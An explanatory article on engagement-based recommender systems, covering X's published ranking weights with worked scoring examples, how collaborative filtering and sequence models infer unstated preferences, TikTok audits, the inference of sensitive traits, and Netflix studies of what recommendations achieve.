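# Recommender systems that optimise engagement: how they infer unstated preferences, whether they harm users, and how governments have responded

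## How a recommender chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Online shops and film services adopted recommenders first. Early social media feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X now order their main feeds with recommenders, which can place older posts above newer ones and add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

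Engagement is recorded behaviour towards an item, such as watching, lingering, clicking, liking, replying or sharing. Most large feeds use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the engagement a model predicts from a given user. Critics hold that such feeds serve people's impulses over their wishes, and that they damage well-being and politics. Defenders reply that what people do is better evidence of what they want than anything they say. Governments in China, the European Union, Australia and the United States have responded in different ways. These disputes depend largely on how the ranking works, and X (Twitter until 2023) has published enough of its code for outsiders to follow a feed from request to screen.

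### One request on X

When a person opens For You, the default feed on X, the software builds a list for that person. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation that accompanies the code, sets out the stages. (xAI is the Elon Musk company behind the Grok chatbot, and it took over X in 2025.)

The system first gathers candidate posts. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. It represents the user and every post as embeddings, lists of numbers learned from past behaviour, and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August 2026 code, the pool contains a few thousand posts. Scoring narrows these to 50, of which the user sees 35. The other 15 are spares, because a safety check after the ranking will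 remove some posts.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked or muted account. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the age limit as 48 hours, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found different limits for different sources of candidates.

A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then takes the record of what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It outputs the probability that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, block its author, report it, and so on. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale counted 22 weighted actions in the May 2026 code, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty predictions in August, some of them quantities such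 as seconds of viewing. The network evaluates each candidate against the user's history alone, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. This lets X store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes.

### The score

At this point the software has a few dozen numbers for each post and needs one. X gets it with a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

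The sum runs over all the actions. Liking, replying and sharing have positive weights, while blocking, muting, reporting and tapping "not interested" have negative ones. The network learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights, and in doing so decide what sort of behaviour the feed should produce. Other platforms use similar formulas. A leaked TikTok document, for instance, gave a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time.

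X's working weights have been public since 13 August 2026, when X added the configuration file that contains them. Web pages disagree about whether the current weights are public, mostly because the answer changed during the year. X published the new code on 20 January, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it on 15 May, but the May documentation gives the formula with only symbols for the weights. Antipov's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing firm Foreground Digital, report the same main figures from the August file. X keeps changing the values, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracks the changes release by release up to early December.

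Twitter had also published ranking code in 2023. *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (Partridge, 2026) lists several weights from that release, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* (helloai) adds the weight for reports. A blank in the table means none of these sources gives a figure.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
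| Repost | 1 | 1 | |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | | |
| Share by copying the link | | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the author | | 4 | 4 |
| Each second of viewing | | 0.004 | |
| "Not interested" | | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take that action, such as liking or reporting the post. When the August file came out, people treated the weights as applying to counts of likes and reports, so they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, the predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the report term is on average less than half the size of the like term. X's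 developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct the error. Foreground Digital points out another comment in the file, according to which each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often the action happens. Copying a link has a weight of 20 partly because hardly anyone does it.

### A worked example

Suppose X is ranking two posts for a user, both from accounts she follows. One is a landscape photograph, and the other is a taunt aimed at a politician's supporters. The weights below are X's actual weights from August 2026. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out all but four actions.

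| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Taunt: probability | Taunt: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.0025 | −0.108 |
| Score | | | 0.068 | | 0.082 |

The recommender chooses the taunt. Although she is less than half as likely to like it and five times as likely to dismiss it, the expected replies outweigh both.

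Now change one weight. By early December X had moved "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. With that value and everything else as before, the photograph scores 0.062 and the taunt 0.051, so the photograph comes first. The user's tastes are the same and so are the model's predictions. (The first two steps of the real change, to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, were rises of exactly 10 percent each. That looks more like somebody turning a dial than like a fresh estimate from data.)

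The taunt example resembles what happened on X. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", ragebait being posts that provoke anger to get a response. Angry replies had led X to show people more of the same. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) quotes the post, in which Bier adds that X gave the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change in the published code is smaller, adding 15 to the reply weight of 5, a fourfold increase, for original posts between two people who follow each other. Even so, if the photograph in the example came from such a friend, its August score would rise from 0.068 to 0.128, well above the taunt's. Bier's figure for the fall in ragebait cannot be checked against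 the code, which contains no data on what users saw.

Ranking by viewing time raises a related worry, that it promotes trashy content which people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* gave this reason for approving of the 2023 formula, which apparently did not use predictions of whether a user would pause on a tweet. X's current formula does use such signals. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so matching a like that was certain to happen would take 125 seconds. Since no like is certain, much shorter viewing times can matter. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a post predicted to hold the user for five seconds earns 0.02, as much as the taunt in the example earns from all its expected likes.

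### After the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that X makes to a ranking based on this score. Posts with a negative total receive scores in a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may rise to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives newcomers a chance to be noticed. When an author has several posts, the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third 43.75 percent, and so on towards a floor of 25 percent. (The multiplier for an author's *k*th additional post is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*k*.) Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The last adjustment trades some score for variety, so that very similar posts do not crowd the feed.

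Separate safety rules then hide some posts. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, because a classifier that catches nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and wrongly hiding a post is worse when the user has chosen to follow its author. Finally, the advertising software may reorder posts so that ads appear only beside content it classes as safe for brands.

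X's spam checker now also labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to a post with that label do not count in the ranking. Mick, who reviews each release with the help of an AI model, could not confirm that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, X has published the architecture of the prediction network but not the trained parameters of the live version, and has blanked out several of the cutoffs in its safety rules. Outsiders can therefore check how a score is calculated, but not what probabilities X would assign to a real post and a real user. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers had already complained that the January release did not offer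 the kind of transparency they could use. The same article notes that no other major social network has made any of its recommendation code public.

### Why engagement

Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X are free to use and earn most of their money from advertising. A feed's daily revenue is roughly the number of users, times the number of posts each user sees, times the share of those posts that are advertisements, times the price of an advertisement. A ranking change that keeps people scrolling immediately increases the number of posts each user sees, without requiring new users or advertisers. The company can measure the gain within days by testing the change on a random sample of users. The record of clicks and pauses also helps predict which advertisements a person will respond to.

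An advertising company that maximises engagement today may lose revenue later, because people who feel that a feed wastes their time may stop opening the app. A company that plans for the long term therefore has reason to care whether users are satisfied. But dissatisfaction takes months to show in the figures and has many possible causes, while extra scrolling shows up the same day. A subscription service has less incentive to maximise engagement because it collects the same fee for two hours of viewing as for forty, though people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel.

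The other reason is that behaviour is much easier to collect than opinion. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as watch time, from which a company infers a preference without asking. Explicit feedback is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a rating, a survey answer or a "not interested" report. Likes fall between the two. Meta's *Ranking and content* counts them among the information that users give directly, but people also like a post to be kind to a friend.

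Viewing times give a recommender more data than surveys do. X's code has a place for a survey at slot 12 of a 35-post feed, and most people scroll past surveys. The same feed can yield 35 viewing times from a user who answers nothing. Viewing times also arrive within seconds, which matters when many posts are stale in two days, and they come from all users, whereas the people who fill in surveys may differ from those who don't. Platforms do use explicit feedback where they get it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes "Show more" and "Show less" buttons that temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it. X also predicts explicit feedback, so a post the user has never seen can lose points because she would probably tap "not interested".

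Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what a person does, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. A feed that learns mainly from behaviour relies on revealed preferences, but what the behaviour reveals is often unclear. The log shows the same forty seconds on a video of a car crash whether the viewer was fascinated, was horrified, or had put the phone down to answer the door.

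## How recommenders infer preferences users never state

A recommender can infer very little from forty seconds of one person's viewing. But the company also has records from everyone else who uses the app, and most of the inference comes from comparing one person's record with the rest. Suppose Ana watches baking videos and has never searched for true crime. If people with histories like hers tend to watch true crime to the end, the recommender will show her some. Engineers call this collaborative filtering, and it doesn't require an explanation of why people who watch baking videos would also like true crime.

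### Taste as a list of numbers

To compare so many records quickly, the software gives every user and every item an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It predicts a user's engagement with an item from the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the first numbers in the two lists together, then the second numbers and so on, and adding the results. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard way to learn these numbers, matrix factorisation. This method starts with a mostly blank table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. It searches for embeddings whose dot products are close to the existing entries, then uses those embeddings to predict the missing ones.

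With two numbers per list, the calculation can be done by hand. The invented figures below show the share of each kind of video that each of three people watched.

| | Bread baking | Football | True crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Chloe | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Ana | 0.74 | 0.26 | ? |

Give Bilal the embedding (1, 0) and Chloe (0, 1). The dot product of (1, 0) with any list is just that list's first number, so each video's first number has to equal the share Bilal watched. Its second number has to equal Chloe's share for the same reason. Bread baking gets (0.8, 0.2), football (0.2, 0.8) and true crime (0.9, 0.1). Ana's own numbers, *a* and *b*, must reproduce what she watched:

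0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.74

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.26

The solution is *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, so the model treats Ana's tastes as mostly like Bilal's and slightly like Chloe's. Her predicted share for true crime is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is higher than for the bread videos she already watches, so the recommender puts true crime at the top of her feed.

In a real system, each list contains dozens or hundreds of numbers. Training starts from random values and adjusts all the lists together, so the results are not as neat as (1, 0), and individual numbers rarely have a meaning that a person could name. The software can work without data on whether a video is about crime, since a column can be just an ID number. But its predictions for Ana depend on her continuing to resemble Bilal, which is a risky assumption when the data covers only three people. Individual oddities average out across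 millions of people, but the result is still a guess about Ana based on what people like her have done.

A table like this has no useful column for a video uploaded a minute ago. Two-tower retrieval solves this by replacing the table with two neural networks, called towers. The user tower takes in what the company knows about a person, such as recent viewing, language and country, and outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding. The item tower does the same for a post, using its author, caption and other features. Training adjusts both networks so that the dot product is high for pairs in which the user engaged and low for other pairs. The item tower can then produce an embedding for a new video before anyone has watched it. Retrieval is also fast, because the company computes the item embeddings in advance. When Ana opens the app, the company runs the user tower once and fetches the items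 with the highest dot products. X's Phoenix component finds its candidates this way.

The design's weakness is that it compares Ana's history with the video only after each network has reduced its input to a short list of numbers. If she likes crime documentaries but can't stand re-enactments, that detail may be lost. Platforms therefore use the towers to pick candidates and a slower model, which examines her history and each candidate together, to rank them.

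### Reading behaviour in order

By 2016, YouTube was using one deep network to generate candidate videos and another to rank them, as *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes. The first network cut YouTube's whole catalogue to a few hundred videos, according to del Río's lecture slides of the same name (2016). It treated the task as classification, predicting which of millions of videos the user would watch next.

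Users' tastes change between a model like this one's rounds of training. In *Monolith*, a paper from TikTok's creator ByteDance, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) write that a user interested in one topic "could shift their zeal every next minute". Their system trains on clicks and likes as they happen and updates the live servers at intervals of minutes. Because the models take up several terabytes, it sends only the embeddings that have changed since the last update, and refreshes the rest of the network less often. Monolith also gives each user and video its own embedding, where many earlier systems saved memory by letting unrelated IDs share one. ByteDance uses Monolith in BytePlus Recommend, a recommender it sells to other businesses.

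*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, treats a person's history as something like a text. Older ranking models relied on thousands of summary statistics, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a topic, and these lose the order of events. The paper instead writes the history as a sequence that alternates between items and what the user did with each one. A network similar to a transformer reads the sequence up to a candidate item and predicts the action that would come next, much as a chatbot's network predicts the next word.

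Meta's model changes one part of the transformer to help capture how strong a taste is. A transformer gives each past event a weight that sets how much attention it receives, and ordinarily those weights must add up to one. A history of three crime videos then looks much like a history of three hundred. The model drops this requirement, so the number of relevant events can affect the result. With 1.5 trillion parameters, it improved the company's metrics by 12.4 percent in live tests. Its quality also kept rising predictably as the computing power used for training grew a thousandfold.

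Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users, has gone further by replacing the separate retrieval and ranking models with one model that generates the list of videos. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 1.6 percent increase in watch time. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the system first gives each video a three-part code that runs from coarse to fine, like a country, a town and a street. It derives the code from the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames, and from which videos the same people watch. The model then generates codes one part at a time, and the software looks up the matching videos.

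OneRec takes as input the user's age and gender, the last 20 videos, 256 videos with which the user engaged strongly, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 more. At the time of the report, it handled a quarter of requests and had raised the time people spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54 percent and in its Lite version by 1.24 percent. Running costs fell to 10.6 percent of the old pipeline's. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) attributes this drop to no longer having to pass data between separate stages.

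Retrieval followed by ranking, as on X, remains the usual arrangement. *UNIQUE* (2026), a September paper from Baidu, describes it as widely adopted, though Baidu has run a combined system in its mobile app since February. Tencent's *TGR* (2026), also from September, covers both designs. One part of its system uses a transformer to score items one by one, and another aims to generate the whole list. The newest systems all process a long record of user actions in order.

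### What a missing click means

All these models must learn from what people didn't do as well as what they did. If a music service has no record of a Radiohead fan playing a certain Radiohead track, she may dislike it, but more probably she has never come across it. Liang and colleagues call this the crux of learning from implicit feedback: "we do not know why an item is unclicked". Methods that count every unplayed track as a rejection will underrate the ones she would most enjoy.

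Their remedy is to estimate whether the user saw the item separately from whether she liked it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the fan has come across any given track, and that she would play a Radiohead track with probability 0.8 if she had. Given that she hasn't played it, the probability that she came across it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

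For a country song that she would play with a probability of only 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.47. A missing play therefore counts much less against Radiohead than against the country song. This is sensible, and it improved predictions on several datasets. The drawback is that the higher the model's estimate that she likes something, the less weight it gives to evidence that she doesn't.

Items that a user ignores are easier to interpret in a feed than in a music library, because the company knows which posts it showed her. But it doesn't know why she scrolled past one. She may have found it dull, seen the news elsewhere, or reached her bus stop. The company also gets no evidence about posts it never showed her, so a recommender that shows only what it predicts she will like can't correct its mistakes about the rest.

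Recommenders therefore mix exploitation, showing items that match tastes already inferred, with exploration, showing unfamiliar items to see how users respond. In *TikTok's secret sauce* (2022), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan judged that TikTok explores more than its rivals. Every new video seems to get some minimum number of views, and if it does well TikTok shows it to larger and larger groups. The app also keeps showing people new topics after it has found some that they reliably watch. It can do this because viewers can skip a video they don't like with one swipe.

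### Unstated, unnoticed, unendorsed or created

Suppose the guess about Ana works, and she watches the crime video to the end and twenty more over the next month. She has an unrecognised preference, which is a tendency to engage with something she never told the app she liked. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

The preference may be merely *unstated*. Ana has read crime novels for years and never thought to tell an app about it. It may be *unnoticed*: she thinks of herself as someone who watches baking, and would be surprised to see how her evenings add up. It may be *unendorsed*, if she knows perfectly well that she watches murders until one in the morning and wishes she didn't. Or exposure may have *created* it. She had no such taste in January, and a month of crime videos gave her one. (Researchers call a change of this kind a preference shift.)

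The stories can overlap. Ana may be glad of a taste she acquired from the feed, as people are glad of a teacher who introduced them to opera, and she may disapprove of a habit once she notices it. But the stories have very different implications for the feed. Acting on a preference she merely hasn't stated saves her the effort of describing it, while acting on one she doesn't endorse works against her own judgement of how to spend the evening.

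A recommender can't tell these cases apart using behaviour alone. It estimates the probability that a person with a given history will watch a given video. If there were four Anas, one for each story, with identical histories, the estimate would be the same for all of them, and equally accurate if they all watched the video. A larger model, or the same kind of data from a million more people, would make the probability more accurate but wouldn't show why each Ana watched.

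Timing alone can't establish that the recommender created Ana's preference for crime videos. Her viewing grows after the feed begins to show crime, but it would also grow if she had always liked crime and the recommender was getting better at choosing which crime videos to show her. To separate the cases, somebody has to ask Ana or run an experiment.

| Case | What Ana might say if asked whether she likes true crime | What else would help to settle it |
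|---|---|---|
| Unstated | "Yes, I always have" | Little, if she is being frank |
| Unnoticed | "Not especially" | Her reaction to her own viewing record |
| Unendorsed | "I watch it, but I wish I didn't" | Whether she would block it if she could decide in advance |
| Created by exposure | Any of these | A trial that withholds crime videos from some similar users, then offers everyone the same ones |

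There is also the dull possibility that Ana has no preference at all and her sister had borrowed the phone.

### What researchers have measured on TikTok

TikTok doesn't publish its predictions, so outsiders use what people see to estimate how much it personalises. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used viewing histories that 347 TikTok users had obtained under European data-protection law and donated to research. They analysed the first 1,000 videos shown to each of the 220 users who had that many. They counted a video as exploitation if it had an evident link to the user's earlier behaviour, such as coming from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or sharing a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. They counted all other videos as exploration.

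Slightly over half the videos counted as exploitation. To estimate how often videos would match by coincidence, the researchers shuffled them between users and found that about 20 percent of them still matched. They conclude that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30 to 50 percent of the videos. The lower figure subtracts the full 20 points, which probably overcorrects, because coincidences can inflate the count only among videos that TikTok did not personalise. Correcting for this gives about 38 percent. Either way, the method could not confirm a link to the user's past for at least half the videos. Some of those may still have matched tastes that the researchers couldn't see, because hashtags are a crude guide to content.

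The study also compared the quarter of users with the most exploitation to the quarter with the least. The top quarter had liked 14 percent of their videos, compared with 3 percent in the bottom quarter, and 30 percent of their videos came from creators they followed, compared with 2 percent. The difference in how much of each video they watched was smaller, at 93 percent compared with 84. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation, but their definition of exploitation already includes both, so part of the gap between the groups results from the definition.

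Sock-puppet audits, which use controlled fake accounts, can measure how fast TikTok responds to a new interest because researchers set when the interest begins. That starting point is unknown in donated histories, so they can't be used to measure the speed of the response. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots between June and August 2024, each for about a week and around 3,000 videos. Some were programmed to act interested in gaming, some in food and some in both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags against the bot's assigned topics. If the video matched, the bot liked it, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot moved on after 5 to 10 percent of the video.

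The share of matching videos usually jumped within the first 200, or about an hour and a half of viewing. On average the jump came after 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both together. Over the whole run, 67 percent of the gaming bots' videos were about gaming. Food made up 52 percent of the food bots' videos, compared with only 2 to 4 percent for the first five gaming bots. The published version (*EPJ Data Science*, February 2026) reports the same rapid reinforcement and a sharp fall in the variety of hashtags as it took hold.

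Yet even for the gaming bots, about a third of the videos remained off topic. The study also had no neutral account for comparison, because TikTok detected and removed the bots with no interests.

This audit is good evidence that TikTok responds quickly, but weaker evidence that it detects preferences people haven't expressed, because liking every gaming video and following every creator is about as explicit as a user can be on the app. An earlier investigation by the *Wall Street Journal* is more relevant. Vombatkere and colleagues recount that the newspaper ran over 100 automated accounts and found that watch time alone was a strong signal. Accounts that lingered on videos about depression were often shown many more of them.

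Within a single session, a recommender may respond more slowly than many users believe. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, observed 68 people using TikTok and collected 2.65 million video views from donated histories. They used an AI model to analyse the footage because tags can be ambiguous, as when one video tagged "reddye" is about hair and another is about food colouring. Recommendations did not reflect what a user had just done. That is compatible with the audit, in which the feed took dozens of videos to change. Over longer periods, feeds became more individual and did not drift towards whatever was trending. Users' topics of interest also kept changing, so the recommender never finished learning them.

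### Sensitive traits

Besides a taste for true crime, behaviour may also reveal things that people have stronger reasons to keep private. In the best-known demonstration, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) compressed the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers into 100 numbers per person, using a technique closely related to matrix factorisation. They then fitted simple statistical models to those numbers. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88 percent of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican the figure was 85 percent, and for a Black and a white American it was 95 percent.

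Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on Likes that reveal little individually. The percentages reported for the model make the method sound more reliable than it would be in practice, because choosing correctly between two people, when exactly one of them is gay, is much easier than identifying the gay people in a crowd where most are not.

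A feed recommender can use such a trait without being trained to predict it. If gay men watch somewhat different videos from straight men, training will tend to place the two groups' embeddings in different regions, because that improves predictions of what they will watch. OneRec takes age and gender as explicit inputs, but deleting those fields would not remove everything that correlates with them from a record of 100,000 videos. A company that held the embeddings could also train a separate model to predict traits from them, using a modest number of users whose traits it already knew.

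Interviews suggest that TikTok users notice personalisation. Vombatkere and colleagues summarise research by Simpson and Semaan, who interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ users and found that the feed affirmed their identities in some ways and violated them in others. In 24 interviews by Lee and colleagues, users recognised parts of themselves in what TikTok showed them. These interviews show how personalisation feels to users, but not how accurately TikTok infers any trait. Measuring that would require the platform's own error rates.

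### Does the feed know users better than they know themselves?

Many people say that recommenders know users better than users know themselves, and personality research offers some support. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, found that a model using Facebook Likes matched people's own personality questionnaires better than their friends' ratings did (a correlation of 0.56 against 0.49). Because the benchmark was people's own answers, this result shows only that the model did better than friends, not that it did better than self-knowledge. More strikingly, the model's scores predicted some life outcomes better than the questionnaires did.

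*They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (Vera and Ghosh, 2025) reports interviews in which users described many mistakes in their feeds that were immediately obvious to them. One participant's friend borrowed their phone to look up a health problem, and videos about antibiotics kept appearing afterwards. Another made a single search and got five weeks of videos on the subject. That participant blocked words such as "wedding" and "bride", but wedding videos kept appearing under other hashtags. Some participants blamed unwanted recommendations on videos that had looped while they weren't looking, and one participant gave up and deleted their account.

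Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence". They interviewed only 14 people, whom they recruited by asking about content they were trying to avoid, so the study doesn't show how common the experience is. The participants' explanations are also guesses about software they couldn't inspect. Still, in the borrowed-phone case, TikTok is unlikely to have discovered an interest in antibiotics that the phone's owner didn't know about.

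The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that TikTok's recommender is a standard one and that the feed seems perceptive mostly because of the app's design. Only about 5 percent of views on TikTok lead to a like, but people swipe past a bad video almost without noticing, whereas on YouTube they have to go back and pick again. Two equally accurate recommenders would therefore seem very different on the two apps. TikTok's design also lets people watch videos they would never have chosen to click on, which may be part of why the feed seems perceptive.

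Viewing is hard to predict in any case. When Masood and colleagues tried to predict from a video's content whether a given user would watch more than a tenth of it, they were right 70 percent of the time. TikTok has far more data and presumably does better. A proper test of the popular claim would ask users to predict their own viewing and compare their accuracy with the recommender's, but none of these studies did this. Even if the recommender were more accurate, that would show only that it can predict what people will watch. It could correctly predict that Ana will watch true crime without detecting that she wishes she didn't.

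Users also act on their own theories of how the feed infers their preferences. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app) and Xiaohongshu. Twenty deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them to steer the feed, and 19 ran searches for the same purpose. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to another when its feed no longer suited them, one of them to "let the recommendation system cool down". Li and colleagues call such behaviour "intentional implicit feedback", meaning actions that look like ordinary use but that users intend as signals to the feed.

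This makes it harder to infer people's tastes from their behaviour. If Ana enjoys a crime video but swipes it away so that she'll see fewer tomorrow, the recommender gets the same record as if she had been bored. She has in effect stated a preference through a signal designed to capture unstated ones. A user may also be thinking of other people. One participant in the Chinese study swiped past unwanted posts instead of pressing "not interested", fearing that if many people pressed the button, the posts would stop reaching those who needed them.

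Strategic users may help or mislead the recommender. Li and colleagues cite a game-theoretic model by Haupt and colleagues in which people choose their first videos partly to shape later recommendations, and the recommender ends up clearly distinguishing their tastes. This requires users and the recommender to interpret the signals in the same way, and in the interviews they often didn't. A fan of the volleyball anime *Haikyuu!!* moved on to another series and searched for it, but the app kept promoting *Haikyuu!!* merchandise.

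Despite the complaints, few of the 34 users wanted the recommender to stop guessing their preferences. Three had turned personalisation off, either to protect their privacy or to avoid getting addicted. All three found the feed much less relevant without it and turned it back on.

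## The case that engagement measures what people want

Defenders of engagement-based ranking would give more weight to those three users' return to personalised feeds than to their reasons for leaving, because when they returned they knew what each kind of feed was like and would have to use the one they chose.

Choosing a film has consequences that answering a survey does not. Someone who says she would like more documentaries loses nothing if she never watches one, and the answer may make her look good. She may also tick the first box just to finish the survey. If she picks the wrong film, she wastes an evening. Behaviour also reflects tastes that she would struggle to describe. She can't rank thousands of films for Netflix, or explain why she likes slow thrillers on Sundays but not after work. Her viewing record gives some idea of both, without any effort from her.

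Defenders of this argument can accept that some clicks don't reflect what people want. A misleading headline gets clicks from people who leave seconds later, but a company that also records viewing time, blocks and return visits can distinguish those clicks from real interest. On this view, a feed full of rubbish is a sign that the company has measured engagement badly and should measure more of it over a longer period. Defenders also expect a company that keeps misjudging its users to lose them to a competitor that judges them better. The alternative is for somebody else to decide what people ought to watch, and defenders doubt that anyone at a technology company or in a government knows this better than the viewers.

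### What better recommendations achieve

If the argument is right, people should benefit when a recommender predicts their behaviour more accurately. To test that, researchers first need to know how much behaviour the recommender causes. Counting clicks on recommendations suggests that they cause 10 to 30 percent of a website's activity, but *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why this is probably too high. A shopper looking at gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat that she would otherwise have searched for.

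At Netflix, about 80 percent of viewing hours start from a recommendation, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. Yet Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate that if Netflix recommended titles at random, the chance that a subscriber plays something on a given day would fall by only 16 percent. (One figure concerns hours and the other days, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

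Zielnicki and colleagues used 35 days of records from about two million American Netflix subscribers in early 2025. The recommender includes some random exploration, which let them compare similar subscribers who saw different recommendations. They built a model of how much each subscriber liked each of roughly 7,000 titles and how much a recommendation added. They checked it against an experiment in which Netflix promoted different categories to eight groups of about a million users. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

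In the model, recommending the same popular titles to everyone would reduce engagement by 12 percent. Going back to matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used a decade ago, would reduce it by 4 percent. The second estimate may overstate the current recommender's advantage, because the researchers used a plain, untuned version of the old method. But they also assumed that subscribers would trust worse recommendations as much as they trust today's, which understates the losses.

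The study also examined why people watch what Netflix recommends. The numbers below show the chance, out of 1,000, that a subscriber plays a particular title. They are invented, but roughly reproduce the study's average results.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average subscriber | 1 | 3 |
| Subscriber whom Netflix would target | 16 | 30 |

A targeted subscriber who gets the recommendation is 29 points more likely to watch the title than an average subscriber who doesn't. Of those points, 15 are there because targeted subscribers were already more likely to watch it. Another 2 are the effect a recommendation has on the average subscriber. The remaining 12 are the extra effect on targeted subscribers, for whom a recommendation adds 14 points instead of 2. In the real data, the three parts were 51.3, 6.8 and 41.9 percent of the gap.

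This helps the defenders, since it suggests that Netflix mostly succeeds by finding people who already lean towards a title. Recommending a title to a random subscriber triples her chance of choosing it, but that chance is very small to begin with. The 41.9 percent is harder to interpret. A targeted subscriber may respond strongly because the recommendation tells her about something she will enjoy, or because she is easily led. The model can't distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that a recommendation for a given title, in a given position on the page, adds the same amount to its appeal for everyone. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

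Aridor and colleagues report an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for one group and gave the other every improvement its engineers made. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent, or about 13 minutes over the whole period for someone who watches an hour a day. Better prediction of engagement also made viewing less concentrated on a few titles, lowering a standard index of concentration by 1.2 percent. The improved recommender suggested the biggest hits less and moderately popular titles more, and viewing shifted the same way.

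It is less clear whether people liked the extra viewing. They watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least 45 minutes (or to the end, if that came sooner) and gave 0.57 percent more thumbs-up ratings. But the number of different titles they played rose by 1.2 percent, so the share that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. One likely reason is that better recommendations lead people to play more titles, and people tend to like the later titles less than the first ones. Aridor and colleagues conclude that subscribers found more good titles and that the average title was of similar quality. Netflix employed or paid every researcher on both papers.

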